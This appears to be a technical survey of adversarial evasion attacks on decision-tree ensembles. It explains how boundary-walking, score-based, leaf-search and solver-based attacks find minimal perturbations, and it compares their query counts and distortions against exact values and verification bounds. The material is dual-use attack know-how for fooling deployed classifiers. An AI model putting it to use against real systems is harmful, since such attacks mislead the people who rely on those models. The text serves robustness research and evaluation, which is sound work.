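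HopSkipJump depends on the normal to the boundary, which is defined on a flat face but not at a corner. Starting from (4, 5) on the face x1 = 4, a first iteration with the exact normal reduces the distortion from 6.40 to 4.44.

If the label is instead wrong only when x1 is above 3 and x2 is above 2, the ray distance is the larger of 3/cos φ and 2/sin φ. It has a kink at the corner (3, 2), but this time the kink is a minimum. The corner is 3.61 from the victim example, and no adversarial example is closer.

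Around this corner, a short probe is adversarial only if it goes both right and up. The average of such probes points along the diagonal, (1, 1). This direction depends only on the shape of the corner, so it is the same wherever the victim example lies. A step in this direction goes from (3, 2) to (4, 3). The line from there back to the victim example at (0, 0) leaves the adversarial region at (3, 2.25), so the distortion rises from 3.61 to 3.75. At the nearest point of a smooth boundary, the normal lies on the line through the victim example, so the attack would return to where it started.

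HopSkipJump checks only that the new point is adversarial, so it accepts an iteration even if the point ends up farther from the original input. The step to (4, 3) is about as long as the attack's step-size rule gives in its seventh iteration. The table continues from there, using the rule's step lengths and exact normals.

| Iteration | Estimated normal | Steps to | Returns to | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
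| 7 | diagonal | (4, 3) | (3, 2.25) | 3.75 |
| 8 | (1, 0) | (4.33, 2.25) | (3.85, 2) | 4.33 |
| 9 | (0, 1) | (3.85, 3.44) | (3, 2.69) | 4.03 |
| 10 | (1, 0) | (4.27, 2.69) | (3.18, 2) | 3.76 |
| 11 | (0, 1) | (3.18, 3.13) | (3, 2.96) | 4.21 |

Each normal is correct for the face where it is estimated, but the step is long enough that the return to the boundary ends on the other face, so the attack zigzags around the corner. The steps shrink only in proportion to 1/√t and are still about half a unit long at iteration 50. An attacker who stores the best example found so far avoids any increase in distortion but still wastes queries, and by iteration 50 each iteration uses about 700 probes.

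### When every probe returns the same label

At the corner (3, 2), a quarter of the probes are adversarial. The share falls quickly when more thresholds meet. Suppose the current example lies at a corner formed by m thresholds in m different features, and crossing any one of them restores the correct label. A random probe moves each feature up or down with equal probability, so the chance that it crosses none of the m thresholds is

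2^−m.

For m = 10, this is 1 in 1,024. HopSkipJump sends 100 probes in its first iteration, and the chance that none of them is adversarial is (1023/1024)^100, or about 91%. If all the labels are the same, subtracting their average leaves 0 for every probe, so the estimated normal has no direction.

Such corners are not unusual. At a local minimum, no small move improves the adversarial example. Moving any changed feature slightly back toward the victim example's value would shorten the distance, so it must restore the correct label. Every changed feature therefore sits at a threshold, and m is the number of changed features. The two local minima of the two-stump model change one feature each, so half of all short probes there stay adversarial. At a local minimum that changes 20 pixels, only about one short probe in a million does.

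Zhang and colleagues give some idea of how crowded these corners are. At each step of their own attack on GBDTs, they take the point of the current adversarial cell that is closest to the victim example, and count the trees with a leaf box whose edge passes through that point. The averages were:

- 13.5 of 300 trees for HIGGS, a particle-physics data set with 28 features;
- 124.7 of 400 trees for handwritten digits;
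- 374.2 of 1,000 trees for telling a 2 from a 6.

The value of m may be smaller than these counts because several trees can share a threshold and because, before the attack reaches a local minimum, crossing an edge doesn't always restore the label.

The lack of information does little harm at a true local minimum, where no small move would help, but it does more harm before the attack gets there. Suppose ten features already sit at their thresholds, while another 50 could still return to their original values. Moving straight towards the victim example crosses the ten thresholds at once and restores the label, so the attack first has to find a direction that moves away from all ten. Random probes rarely find one, and Sign-OPT has roughly the same odds. With 200 random changes, there is about an 82% chance that all of them increase the ray distance. Because Sign-OPT doesn't subtract the average,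 it then moves in a purely random direction.

### How the probe radius matters

The 2^−m calculation is for the worst case, where the example sits exactly at the corner. Bisection stops slightly inside the adversarial region, usually close to one threshold and further from the others. A probe is more likely to cross a threshold when the gap to it is small compared with the distance the probe moves a typical feature.

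Chen and colleagues set the probe length and the bisection tolerance together in HopSkipJump. With d features and a distance D from the victim example, a probe has length D/d and moves a typical feature by D/(d·√d). The bisection stops once it has located the boundary to within a fraction 1/(d·√d) of the line to the victim example. This keeps the leftover gap from being much larger than a probe's movement across the boundary, so on a smooth boundary enough probes land on each side.

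The next table shows the calculation for a flat face and for a corner of ten thresholds, all at the same gap. It assumes that a probe's movement in each feature follows a bell curve, which is very nearly true when there are hundreds of features.

| Gap divided by typical movement | Adversarial probes, one threshold | Adversarial probes, ten thresholds | Chance that 100 probes at ten thresholds all agree |
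|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 2.5% | 8% |
| 1 | 84% | 18% | almost 0 |
| 2 | 98% | 79% | almost 0 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 99% | 26% |
| 4 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 97% |

Doubling the probe length halves the ratio in the first column. On a flat face, longer probes do no harm as long as they reach only that face. In the corner, almost all probes restore the correct label if they are long compared with the gap, and almost all stay adversarial if they are short. Only ratios between about 0.5 and 3 reliably give a mixture of labels, and an attacker who sees only labels doesn't know the gaps. The attacker can adjust the probe length until both labels appear, but every trial uses queries, and there may be no single length that suits ten thresholds at very different gaps.

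Longer probes may also cross thresholds unrelated to the corner. At a distance of 1, HopSkipJump moves each pixel of a 784-pixel image by about 0.00005, roughly one eighty-fifth of a grey level. OPT's random changes move each pixel by about 0.005, more than a grey level. OPT therefore compares distances across several cells. Its estimates can reflect a wider part of the boundary than the nearest corner, but they are less accurate about the face the attack is currently on.

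### Local minima in published examples

Zhang and colleagues give an example with an ensemble of three trees and two features that range from 0 to 25. They measure distortion in ℓ1. The first adversarial example lies at (3, 2), the upper corner of a cell that covers 0 to 3 in one feature and 0 to 2 in the other. Raising either feature slightly past the cell's edge restores the correct label. A boundary-walking attack can stop at this corner or at a second local minimum further along. From the second minimum, the boundary leads to a closer adversarial example, but it first passes through (5, 10), where the distortion is higher, so an attack that accepts only improvements never takes that route. Zhang and colleagues attribute such failures to the "rugged decision boundary", and their own attack avoids them by changing one leaf at a time.

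Neural networks have local minima too. Chen and colleagues warn that HopSkipJump may end in a bad local minimum when the attacker wants a particular wrong label and starts from an arbitrary image with that label. They also suspect that the number of queries the attack needs depends on how smooth the boundary is, but they didn't test this separately.

More queries don't help a walk that has already reached a local minimum. In Cheng and colleagues' test of OPT on a GBDT for handwritten digits, the average ℓ2 distortion was 0.558 after about 12,000 queries and 0.551 after about 32,000. So small a change would be expected if most walks had reached a local minimum by the first measurement, but the walks could also have been close to r*, and the experiment included no exact values for comparison.

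### How much the starting point matters

The most direct evidence comes from Xiao and colleagues (2019), who introduced *BOSH*, a method for running decision-based attacks from several starting points. They ran Sign-OPT on the same handwritten digit from different starting directions and compared the final ℓ2 distortions.

| Model | Attack | Final distortion |
|---|---|---|
| GBDT | Sign-OPT | 0.5 to 1.5 |
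| Neural network | Sign-OPT | 1.36 to 1.55 |
| Neural network | Carlini and Wagner, white-box | 1.41 to 1.47 |

The worst run's distance was about 14% above the best on the neural network, but three times the best on the GBDT. An attacker who ran Sign-OPT once on the GBDT could therefore have concluded that this image was about as hard to attack there as on the network, when another start would have found an adversarial example at a third of the distance. Even that distance, 0.5, is only an upper bound on r*. A boundary with many separate valleys would produce this kind of spread, though one image can't show whether a threefold spread is typical of GBDTs.

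The simplest way to deal with local minima is to run the attack several times and keep the best result. If a share p of starting directions leads to the best minimum, at least one of n independent runs reaches it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 5%, an attacker needs 45 runs for a 90% chance. At 14,000 queries per run, that is 630,000 queries for one victim example.

Sampling random directions works less well than walking along the boundary. Cheng and colleagues tried 300,000 random directions per image on a neural network for handwritten digits, and found an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance of 1.0 for only 2% of the images. OPT reached an average distance of 1.01 with about 126,000 queries.

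### BOSH and the cost of restarts

*BOSH* makes restarts more efficient by combining Bayesian optimisation and successive halving, the two techniques it is named after. Successive halving keeps a pool of walks and drops the weaker ones along the way. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to propose promising new starting directions. The walks come from an existing attack such as OPT or Sign-OPT.

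Successive halving saves queries by stopping most walks early. Suppose an attacker starts 32 walks and drops the worse half after every five iterations until one is left, which then continues to iteration 50. This takes 335 iterations in total, compared with 1,600 if all 32 walks ran to the end.

The risk is that a walk's current distance can poorly predict its final distance. In the two-stump model, a walk at 85° has a ray distance of 7.03 and a walk at 58° has 7.55. An attacker who compared them at the start would drop the second, even though it would eventually reach 4 and the first can't get below 7. The second walk has the shorter distance once it has turned by about three degrees, so each walk in the pool has to run for a while before the first cut. OPT and Sign-OPT run the same risk without this delay when they choose the best of 100 starting directions by distance alone.

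Xiao and colleagues tested the method on two GBDTs, with OPT as the underlying attack. The table shows the average ℓ2 distortion.

| Data | OPT alone | OPT with BOSH | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIGGS | 0.169 | 0.103 | 39% |
| Handwritten digits | 0.952 | 0.722 | 24% |

Most of OPT's adversarial examples on HIGGS were therefore probably far from the nearest ones. These gains are for OPT, but the threefold spread on a single digit was for Sign-OPT, so the gains don't show how much BOSH would improve Sign-OPT on trees. They also don't show how close the improved examples are to r*.

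Xiao and colleagues report that BOSH needs about a tenth as many queries as repeated random starts. But they counted the queries for restarts on a neural network that classifies handwritten digits, where the starting direction matters much less than it does on a GBDT. Restarts help an attacker more on a GBDT, but finding the best local minimum may also take a larger pool of starting directions, so the tenfold reduction may not carry over.

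Zhang and colleagues tested ordinary restarts on GBDTs by running Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump from 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 20 and 40 starting points and keeping the best result each time. More starting points could lower the distortion, but the amount of computation rose in proportion to their number.

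## Attacks designed for step functions

Restarts take many queries partly because each new walk has to find the same thresholds again. An attacker with the model file already has the thresholds and leaf values, and can search over cells instead of points because a cell's label and its distance from the victim example are easy to compute. The attacker can also jump to a distant cell without following the boundary. This search needs no slopes, normals or probes, so kinks and jumps in the ray distance don't affect it, and the remaining difficulty is the number of cells.

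### Trying the cells one by one

The most direct method finds the point nearest to the victim example in each region with the wrong label, then keeps the closest of these points. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, call this the region-based attack. It works on any classifier whose label is constant within flat-sided regions, which includes nearest-neighbour classifiers as well as trees. They prove that it finds the minimal distortion, in time proportional to the number of regions.

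A single tree has only as many regions as leaves, so the exact attack is fast and can be used to measure how far other attacks are from r*. On single trees for nine data sets, the decision-based attack OPT had average ℓ∞ distortions between 1.3 and 2 times the exact value. Papernot and colleagues' nearby-leaf attack did worse than OPT on most of these data sets. On forest-cover records, its average distortion was 0.254, against an exact value of 0.051. Leaves that are close together in the tree can be far apart in the input space.

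For an ensemble, the attack would have to consider every leaf tuple. Yang and colleagues found that most of these were empty in forests trained on real data, but too many remained to search. Their approximate version takes the nearest training examples whose label differs from the victim example's and searches only the cells containing them. With 100 such cells per victim example, it found closer adversarial examples than OPT on five of the nine random forests.

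For those tests, Yang and colleagues had reduced each image to only 25 features. On a GBDT that classifies full digit images, Zhang and colleagues measured an average ℓ∞ distortion of 0.983 for the approximate attack, while the exact average was 0.014. This is probably because two images of different digits nearly always differ by almost the full brightness range in some pixel, and the cell around a training image is too small to reduce that difference much.

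### An exact answer from a solver

To find r* without listing the cells, Kantchelian and colleagues write the attack as a mixed-integer linear program. This is a minimisation problem in which the objective and conditions use only weighted sums of the variables, and some variables must be whole numbers. General-purpose solvers exist for such programs.

The program has two main kinds of variable. Each distinct threshold gets a switch p, which is 1 if the feature is at or below the threshold and 0 if it is above. Trees that use the same threshold share one switch. Each leaf gets a number between 0 and 1, which is 1 if the input reaches that leaf. The conditions then make the variables describe a real input with the wrong label:

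- Switches for the same feature must agree. An input with x1 at most 4 also has x1 at most 9, so p(4) ≤ p(9).
- The leaf variables of each tree add up to 1.
- At each node, the leaf variables on the left add up to at most p, and those on the right to at most 1 − p.
- The sum of all leaf values, each multiplied by its leaf variable, must have the sign of the wrong label.

Only the switches have to be whole numbers. Once they are all 0 or 1, the conditions leave one possible leaf in each tree.

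The distance is also a weighted sum of switches. If the victim example has x1 = 0 and the thresholds for x1 are 4 and 9, the feature contributes

4 · (1 − p(4)) + 5 · (1 − p(9))

to the ℓ1 distance. This is 0 up to the first threshold, 4 between the two and 9 beyond the second. The weights 16 and 65 give the squared ℓ2 distance in the same way. For ℓ∞, the program adds one variable that must be at least as large as every feature's contribution, and minimises that variable.

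Each stump in the two-stump model has only one comparison, so the switches can replace the leaf variables. The ℓ1 program is then short enough to solve by hand:

minimise 4(1 − p1) + 7(1 − p2), subject to 4 − 3p1 − 3p2 ≥ 0.

The left side of the condition is the model's score. A solver first ignores the whole-number requirement and finds a minimum distance of 2.67, at p1 = 1/3 and p2 = 1. No input corresponds to two-thirds of a crossing, but this proves that every adversarial example is at least 2.67 away. The solver then splits the problem by the value of p1. With p1 = 0, the closest solution is p2 = 1, which is a real cell at distance 4. With p1 = 1, the distance is at least 4.67 even if fractional switches are allowed, so the solver can discard that half without exploring it, which completes the proof that the minimum distance is 4.

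This procedure is called branch and bound. Partial crossings can produce false adversarial examples in smoothed trees, but here they only supply lower bounds. With a large ensemble, the solver may have to split the problem many times before the bounds rule out every alternative.

The attacker can enforce each constraint between features by adding one condition. For example, if exactly one of K yes-or-no columns must be "yes", the attacker requires exactly K − 1 of their switches to be 1.

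### Why the general problem is hard

Kantchelian and colleagues show that even finding an input with a positive score, at any distance from the victim example, is NP-complete. A proposed answer to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but no known method finds an answer quickly in every case.

The proof turns 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a tree ensemble. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause. Each variable becomes a feature, with values above 0.5 meaning "true". Each clause becomes a tree that checks its three variables. Only one combination of their values makes the clause false, so only one leaf stands for a false clause.

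For a formula with 13 clauses, the leaf reached when a clause is false gets the value −13, and every other leaf gets +1. If all the clauses are true, the score is +13. If even one is false, the score is at most 12 − 13 = −1. An algorithm that could quickly find an input with a positive score for any ensemble could therefore quickly solve any 3-SAT problem.

The result is about the worst case, and trained ensembles may be much easier. In Zhang and colleagues' tests under ℓ∞, the exact program took 0.013 seconds per victim example on a breast-cancer model with four trees and 52 minutes on a HIGGS model with 300.

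Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, made the program about a hundred times faster on average by checking only whether any adversarial example exists within a fixed radius, instead of finding the smallest distortion. Checking their largest model on a test set of 10,000 digit images still took 5.5 days.

A model can keep the solver running for a long time without being robust. Kantchelian and colleagues trained a boosted model on digit images and altered copies in which up to 28 pixels had changed. The solver had not finished with this model after a day. The model withstood attacks that change few pixels better than any other in their comparison, but under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ it had closer adversarial examples than the original boosted model. Those distances came from unfinished searches, so the true minimal distortions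 are equal or smaller.

Kantchelian and colleagues produced the altered copies quickly with a greedy search that changes the single most damaging feature at each step. The search traverses each tree once, skipping any branch that would require changing a second feature, then combines the results from all the trees to find the best feature and value. This avoids a separate model evaluation for every threshold, but the search misses the benefit of changing two features together.

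### Boosted stumps are an easy case

An ensemble of stumps can have a huge number of cells, but r* is still easy to compute under ℓ∞. Each stump depends on one feature, so the score is a sum of single-feature functions, and each feature can change by up to ε regardless of the others. For each feature, Andriushchenko and Hein sort the thresholds, add up the stump outputs in each interval between them, and keep the most damaging total reachable within ε. If the sum of these totals across features still has the correct sign, no adversarial example exists within ε.

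In the two-stump model with ε = 5, the first feature can contribute +2 and the second only −1, so the score can reach +1. With ε = 3.9, neither feature can reach its threshold, so the score stays at −2. The highest reachable score can change only at radii where the perturbation becomes large enough to cross another threshold, so checking those radii gives r*.

The method's computation grows only slightly faster than the number of stumps. For a model of 16 stumps and a test set of 271,617 inputs, it took 69 milliseconds, while a general solver took 6.5 minutes. The method doesn't carry over to ℓ1 or ℓ2 norms, where the features share the perturbation budget, or to deeper trees, where changing one feature can determine whether another matters.

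### LT-Attack: changing one leaf at a time

For general ensembles, Zhang and colleagues give up the guarantee of an exact answer in return for speed. Their method, LT-Attack, starts from a misclassified input and moves between leaf tuples. Two tuples are neighbours if both are valid and they differ in one tree's leaf. The attack works as follows:

1. Add random noise to the victim example until the label changes, then bisect the line back towards the victim example.
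2. Find the current cell and the point in it closest to the victim example.
3. List the trees that bound this point, meaning those with a current leaf box whose edge passes through it.
4. For each of these trees, intersect the leaf boxes of all the other trees. Every other leaf of the chosen tree that overlaps this intersection gives a valid neighbour.
5. Among the neighbours with the wrong label, move to the one closest to the victim example and return to step 2. Stop if none is closer than the current cell.

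Step 3 saves work without missing any improvement. In a closer cell, at least one feature must be able to move nearer to its original value. The current cell's boundary blocks that move, and that boundary is the edge of some tree's leaf box. Any closer cell must therefore change the leaf of at least one bounding tree.

On a GBDT for digit images, LT-Attack examined an average of 368 neighbours per iteration and stopped after about 159 iterations. On HIGGS it examined only 24 per iteration. It computes each neighbour's score by replacing one leaf value in the current score, so it doesn't have to run the whole ensemble again. Zhang and colleagues estimate that an iteration takes about as much computation as one full evaluation of the model, whereas Sign-OPT uses 200 evaluations just to estimate a direction. On ordinary GBDTs, LT-Attack was faster than Sign-OPT and found closer adversarial examples.

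The tree with two separate adversarial regions shows how LT-Attack benefits from moving between cells. OPT stopped at (9, 0), although the same ray passed through an adversarial cell only 4 away. With a single tree, every other leaf is a neighbour, so LT-Attack moves from distance 9 to distance 4 in one step, despite the correctly classified gap between the two cells.

To handle real ensembles, LT-Attack lets trees that share a threshold change their leaves together. Under ℓ1 and ℓ∞, many neighbours can be equally far away, so the attack breaks ties by ℓ2 distance. When it gets stuck, it makes up to 300 random changes to the current point and continues if one of them leads to a closer adversarial example. It also runs from 20 starting points and keeps the best result.

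### What the choice of neighbours contributes

Zhang and colleagues compared LT-Attack with two simpler searches that also rely on knowing every threshold. The first moves the current point just outside its cell along one feature at a time. The second goes through every leaf of every tree, moves the point into that leaf's box, and runs the whole model to find which cell it has reached. The table shows the average ℓ2 distortion and the time per victim example on ordinary GBDTs, without LT-Attack's random changes.

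| Data | One feature at a time | LT-Attack | Every leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.229 (0.069 s) | 0.108 (0.105 s) | 0.081 (2.37 s) |
| Clothing images | 0.181 (0.061 s) | 0.096 (0.224 s) | 0.080 (3.93 s) |
| HIGGS | 0.011 (0.023 s) | 0.009 (0.031 s) | 0.008 (3.17 s) |

Knowing the thresholds is therefore not enough. On the digits, the search that changed one feature at a time ended more than twice as far from the victim example as LT-Attack. A leaf of a deep tree can depend on several features, so a search that changes one at a time often can't reach it. The difference is much smaller on HIGGS, which has only 28 features.

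Trying every leaf gave distortions about 12% to 25% smaller than LT-Attack's, but took 17 to 102 times as long. Moving a point into a new leaf's box can also change which leaves it falls into in other trees, so this search reaches cells that LT-Attack excludes.

The random changes are also important, lowering LT-Attack's average on the digits from 0.108 to 0.072, though the exact average was 0.043. The search over tuples therefore has its own local minima, and it still gets stuck in some of them even with the random changes.

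### Where single-leaf changes get stuck

The two-stump model has such a minimum. Suppose LT-Attack has reached the cell with x1 at most 4 and x2 above 7, at an ℓ2 distance of 7. It has two possible leaf changes:

- Changing stump 2 gives the leaf values −1 and −1, which restores the correct label.
- Changing stump 1 gives +2 and +2, which keeps the wrong label but increases the distance to 8.06.

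Neither change gives a closer adversarial example, so the search stops. The best cell, at distance 4, has the leaf values +2 and −1, and getting there requires changing the leaf reached in both stumps at once. A random change can help only if it both raises x1 past 4 and lowers x2 to 7 or less. Starting from several points offers a better chance, because some will probably already lie beyond x1 = 4.

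The same labels can come from a single tree of depth 2. Its root sends inputs with x1 above 4 to a leaf with value +1. A second node sends the rest to a leaf with value +1 if x2 is above 7 and to one with value −2 otherwise. In this tree, the leaves at distances 7 and 4 are neighbours, so LT-Attack moves directly from one to the other. A boundary-walking attack would behave identically on both models because it uses only the labels, whereas LT-Attack's neighbourhood depends on how the ensemble divides its decision function among the trees.

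Zhang and colleagues prove that LT-Attack's result is sometimes better than this example suggests. They consider all the single-leaf changes that would bring the cell closer once the attack has stopped, including those that restore the correct label. They show that no valid combination of the leaves involved gives a closer adversarial cell, even if it changes many trees at once.

To see why, suppose such a combination existed. Among the trees it changes, choose the one whose change adds the least to the correct label's margin. If this change lowers the margin or leaves it the same, making it alone keeps the wrong label. If it raises the margin, so do all the others, and since all of them together don't restore the correct label, this one alone can't either. In both cases, the single change would have given LT-Attack a closer adversarial cell, so the attack wouldn't have stopped.

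In the two-stump example, the change to stump 1 first increases the distance, so the theorem doesn't cover stump 1's new leaf. A cell at distance 4 can therefore exist without contradicting the theorem.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the final tuples with the exact solutions, again without the random changes. On HIGGS, the two differed in a median of 23 of 300 trees. The researchers estimate that a search that changed up to eight leaves at once would reach the exact solution for about half of the victim examples in roughly three more steps. But the number of combinations rises quickly with each additional leaf, so such a search could be much slower than LT-Attack.

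### Cube: large jumps guided by the score

An attacker without the model file can still make moves large enough to cross thresholds. Andriushchenko and Hein's Cube attack needs only the model's scores and works within a fixed ℓ∞ limit ε. In each iteration, it selects a random subset of the features, moves each up or down by 2ε, and clips the result to the permitted range, so each moved feature ends at x0 − ε or x0 + ε. The attack keeps the new point only if the score has moved towards the wrong label.

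By default, each feature has a 25% chance of moving up, a 25% chance of moving down and a 50% chance of staying the same. In the two-stump model with ε = 5, one proposal in four raises x1 past 4 and changes the label, so the chance that at least one of ten proposals succeeds is about 94%. With ε = 3.9, no proposal can change the score.

On a larger model, Cube can work toward an adversarial example through many small gains in the score, long before the label changes. A decision-based attacker sees only the label, so it couldn't tell these intermediate points apart. Cube also avoids the problem of choosing a small finite-difference step, because its jumps are as long as the limit allows.

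Long jumps can skip an adversarial cell, just as large finite-difference steps can. Andriushchenko and Hein consider this unlikely when ε is small, and their experiments support this view. On several of their models, which were trained to resist attacks, the share of inputs whose prediction Cube could change equalled the upper bound from verification, so Cube missed no vulnerable inputs on those models.

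Cube is less reliable on ordinary models. On Zhang and colleagues' breast-cancer GBDT, its average ℓ∞ distortion was 0.530, while r* averaged 0.222. On their digit GBDT, the averages were 0.056 and 0.014.

### Lower bounds from verification

Verification proves a lower bound on r* by overestimating what an attacker could achieve. Andriushchenko and Hein's simplest bound separately picks the most damaging leaf that a perturbation within ε can reach in each tree, then adds up their values. If the sum still gives the correct label, no adversarial example exists within ε.

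This bound can be too cautious, because the chosen leaves may not belong to any single input. Suppose the victim example has x1 = 0, and the model has two stumps:

- Stump A gives +1 if x1 is above 4, and −2 otherwise.
- Stump B gives +1 if x1 is at most −4, and −2 otherwise.

With ε = 5, each stump can reach +1 separately, so the bound allows a score of +2. But x1 can't be both above 4 and at most −4, so the highest possible score is −1, and no input at all has the wrong label.

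Chen and colleagues reduce this error by merging trees. Their verification method divides the ensemble into small groups and lists the valid leaf combinations in each. It then treats each group as one larger tree and repeats the process. Merging stumps A and B leaves three valid combinations, with scores of −1, −4 and −1, which proves the model is robust here. Merging all the trees would give an exact answer but could require listing far too many combinations, so the method stops earlier and adds up the worst value from each group. As *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* describes the method, a ten-step binary search then finds the largest radius it can guarantee.

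Zhang and colleagues list these lower bounds next to the exact distances and LT-Attack's results on ordinary GBDTs:

| Data | Norm | Guaranteed by verification | Exact r* | LT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | ℓ∞ | 0.220 | 0.222 | 0.235 |
| Handwritten digits | ℓ∞ | 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.029 |
| Handwritten digits | ℓ2 | 0.013 | 0.043 | 0.072 |
| Handwritten digits | ℓ1 | 0.013 | 0.207 | 0.341 |

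Under ℓ∞, the lower bound on the digits is closer to r* than the attack's result is. Under ℓ1, the bound is only about a sixteenth of r*. One reason is that the bound adds up the groups' worst values, which lets each group use the full distortion budget on its own features. A real attacker can do this only under ℓ∞.

A rough bound can be enough when the exact program is too slow. Andriushchenko and Hein trained a digit model for robustness, and their simple bound showed that its error rate under attacks within ε = 0.3 was at most 15.8%. The exact program gave a figure of 12.5% but took 5.5 days on the whole test set, while the bound took 4.6 seconds.

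### Attacking many examples in a row

The verification graph can also guide an attack. Veritas, a system by Devos and colleagues, picks leaves one tree at a time, allowing only leaves whose boxes overlap. For each partial selection, it estimates the most that the remaining trees could add to the score, then extends the most promising selection. A complete selection is a valid cell, so it gives a real adversarial example if its label is wrong. In 2024, Cascioli and colleagues called Veritas the fastest approximate attack on tree ensembles that they knew of.

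These attacks still solve every victim example from scratch. Cascioli and colleagues examined 10,000 adversarial examples from the exact program on each of two data sets, handwritten digits and web spam, and found that they mostly changed the same features. Fewer than 10% of the features changed in more than 5% of the adversarial examples. The researchers use this pattern to make later searches smaller:

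1. Attack a small batch of examples and count how often each feature changes.
2. Select the most frequently changed 5% of features.
3. For each new victim example, fix all the other features at their original values and remove the branches that it can no longer reach.
4. Attack the smaller ensemble with a short time limit.

In the two-stump model, fixing x2 at 0 turns stump 2 into the constant −1, so only stump 1 still varies, and the attack finds the nearest adversarial cell at distance 4. If the attacker fixes x1 instead, the nearest adversarial cell still reachable is at distance 7, and a search limited to distance 5 wrongly reports that no adversarial example exists.

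A statistical test on a sample of attacks estimates how often such misses occur. If they may be too frequent, the method extends the selection to 10%, 20% or 30% of the features, and finally to 40%. Any adversarial example for the smaller ensemble also works on the full one, because neither the original nor the altered input could reach the removed branches. A failed search on the smaller ensemble doesn't rule out an adversarial example for the full one, so a second version of the method then attacks the full ensemble. This version finds an adversarial example whenever the original attack would have found one.

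Cascioli and colleagues applied the method to both Veritas and the exact program on ten data sets with many features. Average speed-ups ranged from four to nine times, and the largest was 36 times. The speed-ups depend on having many features that rarely matter. On a table with eight columns, 40% of the features is only about three, and leaving one column out could exclude the nearest adversarial example.

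## Measured queries, running time and distance from the optimum

A decision-based attack can be measured by its queries per iteration, its total queries, and how far its final distortion is above the optimum r*. An attack can be low on one measure and high on another. Zhang and colleagues list about 200 queries per iteration for Sign-OPT, 100 to 632 for HopSkipJump, and 100 for Cube, the score-based attack with long jumps. The totals depend on how long each attack runs. HopSkipJump sends 100·√t queries in iteration t, so it reaches 632 per iteration at iteration 40, by which point it has sent about 17,000 in total. The gap to r* is the hardest to measure because it requires computing r* exactly, which can take the solver more than an hour per example on a large model.

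### OPT on two boosted models

Cheng and colleagues trained two GBDTs with LightGBM, a boosting library. One classified handwritten digits with 98.09% accuracy. The other, trained on the HIGGS particle-physics data, had an AUC of 0.8457, which is the chance that the model scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. They attacked 100 random examples and recorded the average ℓ2 distortion at three stopping points.

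| Data | Queries | Average ℓ2 distortion |
|---|---|---|
| HIGGS | 4,229 | 0.346 |
| HIGGS | 11,139 | 0.218 |
| HIGGS | 29,598 | 0.170 |
| Digits | 5,125 | 0.611 |
| Digits | 11,858 | 0.558 |
| Digits | 32,230 | 0.551 |

On the digits, the attack needed slightly more than the 30,000 queries claimed to be enough to reach its smallest average perturbation, but it was already within 11% of that value after 5,125 queries.

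Further queries helped much more on HIGGS, where the last 18,000 or so cut the distortion by 22%. The attack was probably still reducing the distortion when it stopped.

On the neural network for the digits, OPT stopped at a distance of 1.01 after about 126,000 queries. That is nearly twice the distance it reached on the GBDT, where it used a quarter as many queries. Both distances are only upper bounds, so this doesn't prove that the GBDT has the smaller r*.

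### OPT next to exact distances

In their paper on robust trees, Chen and colleagues ran the ℓ∞ version of OPT on XGBoost models. The models for digits and clothing images had 200 trees per class with a depth of 8. On 5,000 images each, the average distortion was 0.072 for digits and 0.049 for clothing, or about 18 and 12 grey levels out of 255. The changes looked like faint noise.

The exact solver handled only two-class models and ran out of time on HIGGS and web spam. The table compares the two averages for the ordinary models it was able to solve.

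| Model | Features | Trees | OPT | Exact r* | OPT ÷ r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDT, breast cancer | 10 | 4 | 0.215 | 0.201 | 1.07 |
| GBDT, diabetes | 8 | 20 | 0.060 | 0.047 | 1.28 |
| GBDT, ijcnn | 22 | 60 | 0.047 | 0.031 | 1.52 |
| GBDT, cod-rna | 8 | 80 | 0.053 | 0.034 | 1.56 |
| GBDT, 2 or 6 | 784 | 1,000 | 0.168 | 0.064 | 2.63 |
| Forest, breast cancer | 10 | 60 | 0.297 | 0.244 | 1.22 |
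| Forest, diabetes | 8 | 60 | 0.093 | 0.072 | 1.29 |
| Forest, 2 or 6 | 784 | 1,000 | 0.180 | 0.121 | 1.49 |

Chen and colleagues call the solver's distortions "comparable" to OPT's. That is fair for the breast cancer dataset, but on the GBDT that classifies the digits 2 and 6, OPT's distortion was more than two and a half times the minimum needed.

OPT came closer to the exact value on ordinary single trees, where its average was 9% above that value for breast cancer, 8% for diabetes and 14% for a radar data set with 34 features.

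### A benchmark on nine data sets

Zhang and colleagues compared newer decision-based attacks with white-box ones. They used pre-trained GBDTs for nine data sets, scaled every feature to between 0 and 1, and attacked 500 test examples, or the whole test set if it was smaller. For the four slowest models, the exact ℓ∞ average covers only 50 examples.

Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump started from one misclassified input, while Cube and LT-Attack, which searches over leaf tuples, used the best of 20 starts. The table shows average ℓ∞ distortions. For data with more than two classes, the tree count covers the two classes involved in the attack.

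| Data | Features | Trees | Sign-OPT | HopSkipJump | Cube | LT-Attack | Exact r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8 | 20 | 0.083 | 0.078 | 0.080 | 0.059 | 0.056 |
| Breast cancer | 10 | 4 | 0.258 | 0.256 | 0.530 | 0.235 | 0.222 |
| ijcnn | 22 | 60 | 0.043 | 0.043 | 0.035 | 0.033 | 0.031 |
| HIGGS | 28 | 300 | 0.009 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Forest cover | 54 | 160 | 0.047 | 0.074 | 0.036 | 0.032 | 0.028 |
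| Web spam | 254 | 100 | 0.013 | 0.023 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.0008 |
| Digits, 2 or 6 | 784 | 1,000 | 0.480 | 0.277 | 0.143 | 0.097 | 0.065 |
| Digits, all ten | 784 | 400 | 0.195 | 0.117 | 0.056 | 0.029 | 0.014 |
| Clothing images | 784 | 400 | 0.155 | 0.065 | 0.038 | 0.028 | 0.013 |

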